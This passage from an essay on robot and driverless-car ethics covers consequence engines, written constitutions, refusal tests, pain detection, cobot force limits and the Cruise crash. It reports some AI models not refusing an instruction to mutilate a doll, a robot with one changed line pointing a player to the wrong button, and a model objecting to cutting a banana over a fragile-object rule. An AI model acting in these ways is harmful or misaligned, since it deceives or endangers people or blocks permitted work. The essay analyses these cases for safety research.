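A neural network called a reward model then learns to calculate scores from a description of the situation and the action. Programmers adjust it until its predicted preferences match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Finally, reinforcement learning trains a second network, the policy, to choose actions with high scores. After training, the car needs only the policy.

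The scores reflect how consistently people prefer one action, not how much harm it prevents. Suppose 95% of raters would rather hit a bin than a dog, and 95% would rather hit a dog than a child. Both differences in score are about 2.9. A planner that used these scores as amounts of harm would treat hitting a dog as half as bad as hitting a child.

### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied this method to crash dilemmas. They designed a small network to take over from a car's ordinary driving software when braking can't prevent a collision. The network can then keep the car on course or make it swerve left or right.

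The team at Stony Brook University wrote 200 scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario consists of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each of the three directions. A codebook gives two "correct" answers for each. The utilitarian answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, which is staying on course in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. The Kantian answer is always to stay on course, because the codebook treats this as a universal duty.

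Separately, two raters from a college population who had not studied these theories compared pairs of actions and chose the more ethical one in each pair. Their preferences made up 70% of the training reward, and basic safety rules made up the other 30%.

The Kantian version learned to stay on course every time. Mbrice and colleagues treated this only as a check that their software worked, since a program that ignored the scenario could do the same. The utilitarian version chose the codebook's answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When they removed the human preferences and trained the network directly on the scenarios' own reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

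Mbrice and colleagues concluded that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction more than saving the most lives, and that the network had accurately learned this preference. They suggested that such training teaches ethics "as humans live it" instead of as philosophers define it.

Their results don't support such a strong conclusion. Swerving left was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios, but the network trained on human preferences never did it. It did swerve right, and a general reluctance to swerve should have reduced both. If the 40 test scenarios had the same mix of answers, left was correct in 20 of them, so the network got 17 of the other 20 right. This looks more like a failure to learn one action than a consistent moral outlook.

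The claim about self-sacrifice is also hard to reconcile with the codebook, where only pedestrians count towards the "utilitarian" answer. If swerving kills the passenger and spares everyone outside, swerving is already the utilitarian answer. Self-sacrifice can therefore explain a wrong answer only if the car also hits more pedestrians than necessary. Mbrice and colleagues also say that the reward model overfitted to noise in the human preferences, which conflicts with their claim that the network learned those preferences faithfully.

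No whole number of correct answers out of 40, 160 or 200 gives 90.3%, so the figure may be an average over part of the training rather than a test result comparable with 42.5%. Reaching 90.3% also isn't very difficult, because the network receives the number of pedestrians in each direction, and a program that only compared those three numbers should match almost every utilitarian answer.

Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters are too few to show whether a preference is widespread or peculiar to one person. An earlier experiment, reported in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), suggests that other people might have answered differently. Its participants drove a virtual car and generally spared the larger group.

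### What the network would need on a road

The Ethical Decision Head would be fast enough. Its policy has about 44,000 adjustable numbers, and a car's computer could run a network of that size in much less than a millisecond. The difficulty is getting it accurate information within the same fraction of a second.

A car has to detect every pedestrian in each direction to count them correctly. The research detectors described earlier missed an average of 22% of pedestrians in single photographs when they accepted detections with scores of 0.25 or above. If each miss were independent, a car with such a detector would find both members of a pair only 61% of the time. In the other 39% of cases, it would find at most one of them and could not tell that the pair outnumbered a single pedestrian. A robotaxi with several sensors should do better, but people in a group often block one another from view.

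The car must also predict the outcome of each action. A pedestrian who is to the left now may have moved by the time the car gets there, and hitting someone may cause anything from a bruise to death. The 40 numbers describe the scene before the choice, and the codebook turns them directly into casualties. On a real road, the car would have to estimate those casualties from uncertain predictions, as the Munich planner does.

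A more serious weakness is that Mbrice and colleagues did not let the network brake. They reasoned that it takes over only when braking cannot prevent a collision, but braking can still make the collision much less severe. A car travelling at 25 mph needs at least 6.3 metres to steer round a person. If it brakes at 7 m/s² in its own lane from that distance, it hits the person at about 14 mph. If it swerves into somebody else without braking, it hits them at about 25 mph. A rule that only counts victims treats these two collisions as equally bad.

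Like emergency steering, the network could swerve into someone because of a false alarm. Designers could reduce this danger by requiring a higher level of certainty before the network takes over, but at 25 mph the car would have only 0.23 seconds to reach that level.

Human judgements would be easier to use in ordinary driving, where the planner has more time and its choices are less drastic. Krügel and Uhl suggested training driving software on citizens' judgements, possibly collected through a popular vote. They argued that people can decide calmly in advance how cars should share risk, whereas drivers in traffic tend to put their own interests first. A planner already estimates most of the information it would need to apply these judgements, such as how far away each road user is and whether it is a cyclist or a car. But it usually can't detect how many people are in another car, which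 was the factor that most clearly influenced participants' choices. Krügel and Uhl expect that connected vehicles could one day share this information.

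## Robots that reason about consequences and written rules

A network trained on people's judgements can choose an action without predicting its consequences. A robot can instead simulate each action it might take next and reject those that would hurt someone, or it can check its actions against rules written in ordinary language. Both methods can deal with situations that nobody has judged in advance, but they take time.

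### The consequence engine

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe a component called a consequence engine, which runs alongside a robot's ordinary controller. For each possible next action, it simulates what would happen to the robot and to anyone nearby, then scores the danger to each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In their example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground and the robot has four options:

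| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

If all the actions are equally safe for the person, the robot protects itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous to the person. Here, it moves ahead and to the right and accepts a minor collision. This resembles the lexicographic order described earlier, with the person's safety ranked above the robot's own. That ranking doesn't make the robot freeze in this case, because the engine also predicts what will happen if the robot does nothing.

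A Robohub article describes the engine as a governor that blocks bad actions and leaves the controller to choose among the rest. In the example, however, the engine blocks three of the four actions, so it effectively determines what the robot does. It can also send the robot into danger to protect someone else, which a safety filter that only keeps a robot away from people would not do.

### One robot to save, then two

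Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A had the engine, and Robot H stood in for the human. Robot H drove straight ahead and steered round obstacles but could not detect the hole, a virtual square 60 centimetres wide in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. A tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and a laptop ran the simulations. The simulator worked about 600 times faster than real time, so every half second it could simulate about 30 different actions for ten seconds each.

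When robot A was alone, it always avoided the hole. In every run where H was heading for the hole, A left its route and drove into H's path, which triggered H's obstacle avoidance and turned it away. A then continued to its own destination.

The team then added a second stand-in, H2, so that two robots approached the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, A saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, so it saved at least one about 58% of the time. In one failed run, A had detected the danger to both robots by 5.7 seconds after the start. At 7.6 seconds it was still caught between them, and by 10.5 seconds it was too late to save either.

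A dithered because its engine gave it no reason to prefer H or H2, and it tried to rescue both at once. The engine also had no memory and started again every half second from the robots' current positions, so nothing kept A on a rescue it had begun. A's successes depended largely on chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, and sometimes the engine detected danger to H or H2 one update before it detected danger to the other. A then set off towards the robot in danger and, if it had enough time left, saved the second one too.

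A simple tie-break would probably have saved more robots. A saved 22 of the 66 in danger, but it would have saved at least 33 by picking one at random in each run and sticking with it, provided that it could always reach the one it picked. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out such a rule because they thought the choice of rule was an ethical decision, not an engineering one. That is a good reason to consult other people about the rule, but a robot without a rule still makes a choice, and in 14 runs A made the worst one available and saved neither robot. A random choice would at least treat both people equally.

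In *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield (2014) thought that even "minimally ethical" robots could be useful, though he didn't claim that an ethicist would accept this robot as ethical. The test conditions were also easy. Robot A moved at no more than about 10 centimetres a second, its programmers had told it where the hole was, and it assumed that H would keep going straight. Frequent updates corrected small errors in that assumption, but a person who changed direction suddenly would be harder to intercept.

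### The ethical layer

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) developed the idea into an "ethical layer" that checks a robot's proposed behaviour before the robot acts. They tested it with two small humanoid NAO robots, one of which again stood in for the human. The arena had two destinations, one designated as dangerous.

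About once a second, the robot worked out where the "human" was going from the direction of its gaze. It considered up to five places to go itself: the two destinations and three points along the human's expected path. For each, it predicted where both robots would end up and calculated a safety level, I, from the final distance d in metres to the dangerous place:

I = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

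The human's safety level, I, is 0.08 at the dangerous place, 0.5 at 25 centimetres away and 0.92 at 50 centimetres. If an action would leave the human's level at 0.75 or below, or within about 36 centimetres of the danger, that level alone becomes the action's score. Otherwise, the score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it obeys the human's orders.

The robot behaved as intended in four experiments. It avoided a dangerous place when nobody else was at risk, but went there when the human ordered it to. It also approached the dangerous place to stop the human from reaching it. In the last experiment, it delayed following an order so that it could rescue the human, then obeyed once the human was safe.

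The layer also imposed the best action only if it scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best, so small random changes in the scores could not make the robot switch back and forth. But this margin wouldn't help the robot choose between two people in equal danger. If it had already started one rescue, it would continue, as a designer would want. Otherwise, it would carry on with its errand, because neither rescue would beat the other by 0.2. A robot needs both a way to choose between equal options and a reason to stick with its choice. Vanderelst and Winfield didn't test the layer with two people to save.

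### What formal verification can prove

Keeping the layer separate from the rest of the controller lets engineers inspect it on its own and verify it formally, which means proving that its decisions always follow a stated rule. To support this, researchers have developed a declarative language for specifying consequence engines, in which a programmer states the rule instead of the steps for applying it.

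The rule in the hole example is simple enough for a computer to check by brute force. Four actions, each with two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, give 11⁸, or about 214 million, combinations. A program could go through them all and confirm that the robot never picks an action that, by its own scores, is worse for the person than another on the list.

Like the proof for RSS following distances, this one depends on accurate inputs. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will stop at the kerb, the robot will act on that mistake even if its rule has been fully verified.

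### How one line can make the robot harmful

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed that a small change can turn a robot's ethical layer against the person it is meant to help. In their version of the shell game, one robot stood in for a human player, who had to guess which of two large buttons on the floor would bring a reward. A second robot, the assistant, had the answer. When the player headed for the wrong button, the assistant waved its arms to point out the right one.

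Vanderelst and Winfield then changed a single line of code, the one that calculates how desirable an outcome is. In one version, the assistant went to the winning button and got in the player's way. In a second, aggressive version, it pointed to the wrong button whenever the player was about to win. This version needed only a minus sign in front of the player's score, since a robot needs the same knowledge to predict what will harm someone as to predict what will help them.

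They worried that a manufacturer might exploit this for profit, or that a user or support engineer might choose harmful settings by mistake. They suggested hard-coding the rules so that users and support engineers could not change them. Even so, they concluded that the risks raised "serious doubts" about putting explicit ethical decisions into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

Their demonstration is a strong argument for adding a separate safety filter, but a weaker one for removing the safety score. Any planner that scores people's safety has the same weakness, including the Munich planner described earlier. If someone reversed the sign of its risk term, that planner would prefer the more dangerous of its valid trajectories. Its maximum acceptable risk would still exclude the worst ones, because that limit doesn't depend on the score.

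### Writing a constitution for a robot

A consequence engine can avoid only the hazards its programmers have described to it, and homes contain too many to list, such as a soft toy on a hot stove or peanuts served to someone with an allergy. Large AI models trained on text and images already contain a great deal of information about such dangers. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that when someone asked roboticists in 2009 about building in Asimov's laws, they objected that the laws were in English. That objection is much weaker now that large AI models can follow rules written in plain language.

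The Google DeepMind team calls a list of such rules a constitution. To use one, a programmer puts it at the start of the text that the model receives. The team generated the rules from examples of danger:

- It took ordinary pictures of homes and offices, recorded by robots and by people wearing cameras.
- A model proposed a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added it.
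- The first model then wrote instructions that would be good or bad in that scene, along with a rule to prevent the bad ones. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.
- To combine the rules, a program went through them in turn and kept each one only if the list didn't already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict.
- In some versions, a model also invented a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result, then amended the rule to deal with it.

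The last step resembles how lawyers handle exceptions. A strict ban on injuring humans would stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the amended rule requires the robot to minimise harm.

Sermanet and colleagues tested these constitutions on ASIMOV, a collection of questions drawn from the altered images, American hospital injury reports and invented dilemmas. The model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, and its score was how often it agreed with people. The table shows some results for one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro:

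| Rules given to the model | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| None | 83.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 86.7% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% |
| Two lines about a "good person", amended once | 88.8% |

The paper's headline score of 84.3%, for the 128-rule constitution, is the average of the 87.7% in the table and the 80.9% that the model scored when told to treat good as bad and bad as good. In normal use, the constitution raised agreement by only about four percentage points. Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because the model without rules had to judge whether an instruction was "undesirable", which is vaguer than whether it broke a rule. One set of generated rules made the model's judgements worse.

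The two-line constitution did about as well as the 128-rule one. Their scores differed by one point, which could easily be chance in a test with 1,140 human labels. This matters for a robot that has to decide quickly, because the model must process all of the longer constitution, which runs to nearly 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. Long, specific rules did help when the model had the reversed instruction, because a rule such as staying inside a fence leaves little room for interpretation.

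Applying written rules also takes common sense. In a live demonstration, the system correctly allowed someone to cut a banana with a knife and objected when a hand was on the board instead. On another occasion, it objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile objects. That mistake is harmless, but a robot that refused to cut a seat belt after a crash because of a rule protecting property would be dangerous.

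### Recognising physical danger

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a harder successor with 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images paired with a robot's physical limits. Its results cover the leading models of September 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. They were less accurate at predicting the effects of actions, which a consequence engine depends on. The best score was 74% for predicting whether an action would raise or lower the danger, and 66% for predicting how serious an injury would be after the action. Accuracy was also lower on videos than on text, falling by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1.

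The models did worst at respecting a particular robot's limits. A typical instruction said that the robot could not lift anything over 20 kilograms and asked the model to point to the objects it could safely pick up. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the answers included an object the rule excluded. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on just 200 examples of listing the objects and checking each one against the rule. It broke the rules less often than any of the major models, and its written reasoning became 50% shorter. Careful reasoning can therefore be short, though even a short text takes time to produce.

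The video test also measured timing. Human raters marked the last moment at which a humanoid robot could still prevent the injury, and the models estimated it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second in 56% of the videos. A robot that acts even half a second too late doesn't prevent the injury. At the Waymo car's speed in Santa Monica, half a second is 3.8 metres, about as far as the car travelled while braking. The models could finish watching each video before answering, so the test measured their judgement of when to act, not how fast they could respond.

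According to IT Brief UK, Google described Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, as its safest robotics model so far on the second benchmark. Google DeepMind (2026) also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how a model coordinates safety measures and deals with uncertainty while directing a robot. *ARC* (2026) argues that passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient, because the test doesn't certify the whole machine or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. That seems right, since the same model might control a light arm behind a fence or a heavy one in a kitchen.

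### Refusing dangerous instructions

A robot can also cause harm because someone tells it to. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six recent models control of a two-armed robot and four unsafe instructions, involving a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate the doll in most trials. The other two, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, did not usually refuse.

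Refusing in most trials would be a poor record for a safety device. The experiment also used a separate guard that kept every movement within the arms' operating limits, but that guard can't distinguish a doll from a loaf of bread.

*LEASH* (2026) proposes a more thorough safety layer for robots that large models control. It adds three checkpoints that use the same safety policy as the planner. Sharing a policy keeps the planner and checkpoints consistent, but a danger that the policy leaves out could get past all three checkpoints. An independent distance or force limit would still protect people from some of those dangers.

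### A driving system that consults Confucian principles

Researchers have also applied written principles to driving. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes CPW-Drive, which draws its principles from 131 Confucian classics. A language model extracted keywords from the texts, and the team reduced 40 candidates to ten principles, including benevolence, moderation, courage and trustworthiness.

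The team linked the principles to 135 worked examples because a word like "benevolence" is too abstract to determine when a car should change lanes. Each example contains a traffic situation, the relevant principles, a line of reasoning and an action. A language model wrote the first versions, and people corrected or removed the bad ones. While driving, the system finds the three examples most similar to the current traffic, comparing where the vehicles are now and where they will be in one second. The language model uses these examples to choose one of five actions: change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down or carry on.

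Bi and colleagues tested the system in a motorway simulator, with 200 runs at each of three traffic densities. A run succeeded if the car made 30 decisions, one for each simulated second, without crashing. They also tested versions with some parts missing:

| Version | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 86% | 72% |
| Same examples without the principles | 85.5% | 77% | 67% |
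| Principles without the examples | 92% | 82% | 69.5% |
| Examples without the principles, plus advice to drive cautiously | 93% | 76% | 55% |
| Neither examples nor principles | 84% | 70% | 57% |

The principles seem to have helped in light and medium traffic. The five-point difference in heavy traffic could be due to chance, given how much the results varied between rounds. General advice to be cautious worked just as well in light traffic but much worse in heavy traffic, where a car sometimes has to change lanes or speed up to stay safe. The principles may have encouraged a better balance between caution and action. But the test didn't compare Confucian principles with those of any other tradition, so it doesn't show that their source mattered.

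The full system beat the three other language-model drivers in the study, the best of which scored 47% in heavy traffic. But the full system still crashed in 28% of its heavy-traffic runs, each simulating at most half a minute of driving. The simulation contained no pedestrians or cyclists, so it provides little evidence of how the system would treat people outside a car.

### How long the reasoning takes

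CPW-Drive needs about 20 seconds on average to make a decision. A half-minute run would take about ten minutes of computing, which is possible only because the simulated traffic waits. The table shows how far a car would travel at 25 mph while each of the systems described above completed one decision:

| System | Time for one decision | Distance at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence engine | 0.5 s | 5.6 m |
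| Ethical layer | 1 s | 11 m |
| CPW-Drive | 20 s | 224 m |

A car with a 0.7-second delay needs 16.7 metres to stop from that speed. It would travel a third of that distance during one round of the consequence engine's simulation, and another third if the engine revised its decision once. In Tempe, Uber's sensors registered the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, which would have been too little time for CPW-Drive to finish a single decision.

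The figures for the two older systems come from slow robots in tidy arenas, and a modern computer could run the same simulations much faster. But on a real street, a robot would have to simulate more people, and each person could do more than walk in a straight line. The consequence engine considers 30 actions and assumes one path per person. If it considered ten possible movements for each of three people, it would need 30,000 simulations to cover every combination.

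Jindal and colleagues found that smaller, faster models generally recognised dangers less well than larger ones. GPT-5-mini, for example, was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at identifying the likely injury. Giving a small model more time to reason narrowed the gap in following physical limits, but this uses up some of the time the small model saves. Running the model on the robot itself avoids waiting for a reply over a network. One such model is Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements.

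In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) wrote that robots must "think fast" as well as understand the space around them. Google built their model, which interprets scenes and organises tasks, on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its faster models. *LEASH*, published in November 2026, still lists slow execution as a drawback of robots controlled by large models.

### Pairing a slow reasoner with a fast controller

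The usual remedy is to have a large model interpret the scene over a second or more while a smaller program steers and brakes many times a second, using the large model's latest interpretation. If the large model is late, the smaller program continues without waiting for it.

Waymo's software, which the company described publicly in December 2025, uses a version of this design. It combines fast- and slow-thinking AI to predict what other road users will do (Jones, 2025, *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*). The slow part therefore contributes to prediction, before the car chooses its path. Jones's report gives no response times for either part, so it doesn't establish how quickly the slow part's conclusions can change what the car does.

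Google's robots also separate slow reasoning from fast reactions. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of safety, including reasoning about danger before acting and simpler systems that prevent collisions. The reasoning might stop a robot from handing hot coffee to a child, while the collision systems might stop its arm from hitting the child. Both are needed because a collision detector has no information about the coffee, and a reasoning model may be too slow to stop the arm.

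Suppose a car's slow model takes two seconds to interpret a street. At 25 mph, the car covers 22 metres in that time, which is more than its stopping distance. If a child runs out, the model's output will come too late. But if the model recognises a school and parents waiting at the kerb two seconds before the child appears, it can signal the fast controller to slow to 15 mph, from which the car can stop in 7.9 metres. Even a model as slow as CPW-Drive could suggest a different street at school closing time.

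Designers have to decide what happens when the slow model and the fast controller disagree. The safest arrangement lets the slow model tighten the fast controller's limits at any time, by lowering the speed or widening the gap, but makes it harder to loosen them. A wrong or late warning then usually causes a delay, while a wrong all-clear is more dangerous. In Austin, a remote worker's mistaken "No" sent a stopped car past a school bus. The car has to act on some all-clears to move again, but it can first require fresh sensor readings to agree with the slow model, and it can stop again if the fast controller detects someone in the way.

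## Detecting pain and distress

A fast controller can stop a robot when someone gets in its way, but cannot tell whether that person is already hurt. Responding to someone's pain involves four separate abilities. A robot can detect outward signs of pain, such as a grimace. It can infer from those signs, or from what has just happened, that someone is suffering. It can take that suffering into account when choosing an action. In theory, it might also feel something itself.

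A machine can detect signs of pain without taking them into account in its actions. A hospital monitor, for example, may record grimaces but take no action. A machine can also give great weight to avoiding pain without detecting it, as a factory arm does when it keeps its contact force below the level that hurts.

### Reading pain from a face

Most automatic pain recognition is based on the Facial Action Coding System, which divides facial expressions into numbered movements called action units. Prkachin and Solomon studied pictures of 129 people with shoulder pain and found six action units that went with it. Four trained coders rated their strength from 1 (a trace) to 5 (the maximum). *Classification of elderly pain severity from automated video clip facial action unit* gives the formula that came out of this work:

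pain score = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

AU4 lowers the brow, AU6 and AU7 tighten the area around the eyes, AU9 wrinkles the nose, and AU10 raises the upper lip. AU43 closes the eyes and adds 0 or 1, so the score runs from 0 to 16. Someone with a lowered brow at 2, eye tightening at 3 and 2, a raised lip at 1 and open eyes scores 2 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 6.

The formula measures a facial expression that can have causes other than pain. A pedestrian squinting into low sun also lowers the brow and tightens the eyes, and could easily score 5.

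Software learns to calculate the score from examples, usually the UNBC-McMaster videos, in which people with shoulder pain move their arms. *Pain in 3D* (2025) lists earlier results on these videos. In most of the tests, any score of 1 or more counted as pain. The detectors' AUROC, which is the chance that a random frame with pain gets a higher rating than a random frame without it, ranged from 0.80 to 0.93.

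Those figures look better than the detectors would be in use. Two of the more recent ones, with an AUROC of 0.87 and 0.88, had F1 scores of 0.59 and 0.55. F1 combines the share of painful frames that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × found × correct / (found + correct)

If a detector with an F1 of 0.55 found 60% of the painful frames, about half of its alarms would be false. Most frames show no pain, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. The imbalance can also lead a network to predict "no pain" for every frame. *Pain in 3D* counters this with an extra output trained only to distinguish pain from no pain.

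The labels are noisy too. If one coder sees a trace of a lowered brow and another sees none, the frame's label can change from "pain" to "no pain". Someone in constant pain whose face relaxes for a moment scores zero for that moment. A detector that matched the labels perfectly would reproduce these errors.

### New people and busy wards

A robot in a hospital or on a street will meet people who were not in its training videos. *Pain in 3D* therefore tests its detector only on people it was not trained on. *Disentangled Source-Free Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition with Neutral Target Data* (2025) adjusts the software to each person using recordings of their neutral face, which is practical because the detector can be calibrated without causing the patient pain.

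Pain is harder to detect in real settings than in a laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence for Patient-Reported Outcomes in Oncology*, a review from June 2026, notes that traditional systems often perform poorly in places like cancer wards. It also reports that a newer network, which examines separate regions of the face, achieved an F1 of 0.77 in critically ill patients. That score is encouraging, but it can't be compared directly with the shoulder-pain results because the share of frames showing pain may differ.

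Some systems also measure signals such as skin conductance, pupil size or heart activity. According to *Problems of video-based pain detection in patients with dementia*, these mostly indicate arousal, while facial expressions are more specific to pain. That suits a robot, which usually has a camera but no electrodes. *ReMiX-MAE* (2026) tries to make up for missing sensor channels using only ordinary colour video of patients' faces.

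### People who cannot report pain

Pain is subjective, so doctors treat a patient's own report as the "gold standard". *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, a review from February 2026, points out that self-reporting is less feasible for people with cognitive impairments. Automatic pain recognition would help these people most, but its accuracy is also hardest to check for them because there are fewer reliable self-reports to compare it with.

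The results for dementia are fairly good. Rezaei and colleagues trained a model that compares each frame with a reference frame to detect changes of expression, and tested it on older people during potentially painful physiotherapy. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* reports that the best models scored 0.86 for people with dementia and 0.85 for people without it, on a scale like AUROC's. But the test compared the model with the facial pain score, so it doesn't show how well the model detects what people feel.

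The same review describes work by Kunz and colleagues, who found that patients with dementia showed stronger facial reactions to pain than other people did. A given score may therefore correspond to different amounts of pain in different patients.

Carers already use such software. In *Faces of Pain in Dementia*, Atee, Hoti and colleagues (2022) examined assessments of 3,144 people with dementia, whose average age was 83. These came from 389 users of PainChek, an app that analyses the face as part of a wider pain assessment. The study shows that face analysis is practical on a large scale, but not how accurate it is, because many of the patients could not confirm or deny the result.

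Infants cannot describe their pain, and their faces differ from those of adults with shoulder pain. Researchers have therefore built separate infant datasets, including iCOPEvid and the Acute Pain in Neonates database, both of which appear in *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* (2025).

Some people in pain show little or nothing, and an unconscious person may show no expression. A surgical mask can hide the nose and upper lip, which removes up to 5 of the 16 points. Pain detectors may also work less well for people who are rare in the training data, as pedestrian detectors do. Synthetic faces such as those in *SynPAIN* (2025) could help test for this, because a designer can change a face's apparent age or skin tone without changing the expression. However, synthetic faces can't show whether real people of different ages and backgrounds express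 pain in the same way.

This suggests that a robot should treat signs of pain as a reason to stop, but should never continue just because it detects none.

### Pain limits measured in advance

Factory engineers measure pain beforehand so that robots don't have to recognise it. Collaborative robots, or cobots, work beside people without a fence, so they sometimes bump into people. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, treats any unintended contact as a hazard. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, such contact must not go beyond the onset of pain, and the specification does not allow even slight injuries.

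The specification sets limits for 29 places on the body. It distinguishes clamping, in which the robot traps a body part against something, from a brief impact. Roberta Nelson Shea of the cobot manufacturer Universal Robots explained in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* that people can tolerate much more force in a bump than in a squeeze. Three of the force limits are:

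| Body region | Clamping | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Face | 65 N | None given |

Separate pressure limits cover small or sharp contact areas.

An engineer can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring. If k is its stiffness, a force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting this equal to the energy of the impact gives:

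v = F / √(μk), where μ = 1 / (1/m_person + 1/m_robot)

For the hand, the specification uses a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, so a robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg may hit a hand at up to 1.4 m/s. The chest is softer, but its effective mass is 40 kg, so it moves away less easily and the limit is 0.63 m/s. A controller can apply these limits instantly because engineers work them out before the robot starts moving.

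The pressure limits come partly from an experiment at the University of Mainz with 100 volunteers. A machine pressed on each volunteer's body with increasing force, and the volunteer pushed a button when it began to hurt. *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, calls the group representative. Standards writers then selected limits from the distribution of results. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, older limits came from published literature and occasional laboratory tests.

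This is better evidence than most robot safety rules have, but incomplete. The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2019) wrote that most of the limits in the first edition were provisional. The limits for impacts came from literature reviews, according to *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which describes a clinical trial of pain from impacts. In a larger experiment, researchers have since applied impacts and pinches to 112 people at 28 places on the body. People's pain thresholds also vary considerably, so any limit will be too high for someone.

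The online guide *Cobot Safety* states that the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2 incorporated the specification without changing its limits. According to *Collaborative Safety*, from the German standards body DIN, work began in June 2025 on a successor devoted to biomechanical thresholds, ISO/AWI 15066-1.

The limits apply to industrial workplaces, so they are a poor guide for a robot that lifts frail people or plays with children. They also don't make a dangerous tool safe. Nelson Shea asked whether a weak, force-limited robot would still be acceptable if it were handling a knife. The limits wouldn't work in traffic either, because by the formula above, a 1,500 kg car could touch someone's chest at no more than 0.28 m/s, or about 0.6 mph. A car must avoid contact altogether, and if it fails, it has to respond to someone who may be badly hurt.

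### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, then drove on with her underneath. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from two reports Cruise had commissioned.

The woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The main events, timed from the moment the Cruise car hit her, were:

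| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the woman indicate a possible collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its front wheel runs over her |
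| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that this second movement probably worsened her injuries, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *GM's Cruise recalls all its driverless cars after pedestrian hit and dragged* (2023).

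According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software chose whether to pull over or stay put after a crash partly based on where the impact had occurred. It mistook this crash for a side impact and tried to pull over, which was meant to be the safe choice. The car stopped only because the woman's legs resisted its movement, making a wheel spin. The software registered a fault and brought the car gradually to a halt. Otherwise, it might have driven up to 100 feet.

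A pain detector would probably not have helped, because her face was under the car. But her lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly without classifying or tracking them. More importantly, the software had been tracking a pedestrian until moments before the car hit something, and then could no longer find her. Koopman argued that this history alone should have kept the car still until a remote worker approved further movement. One of the commissioned reports accepted that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would have investigated before driving on.

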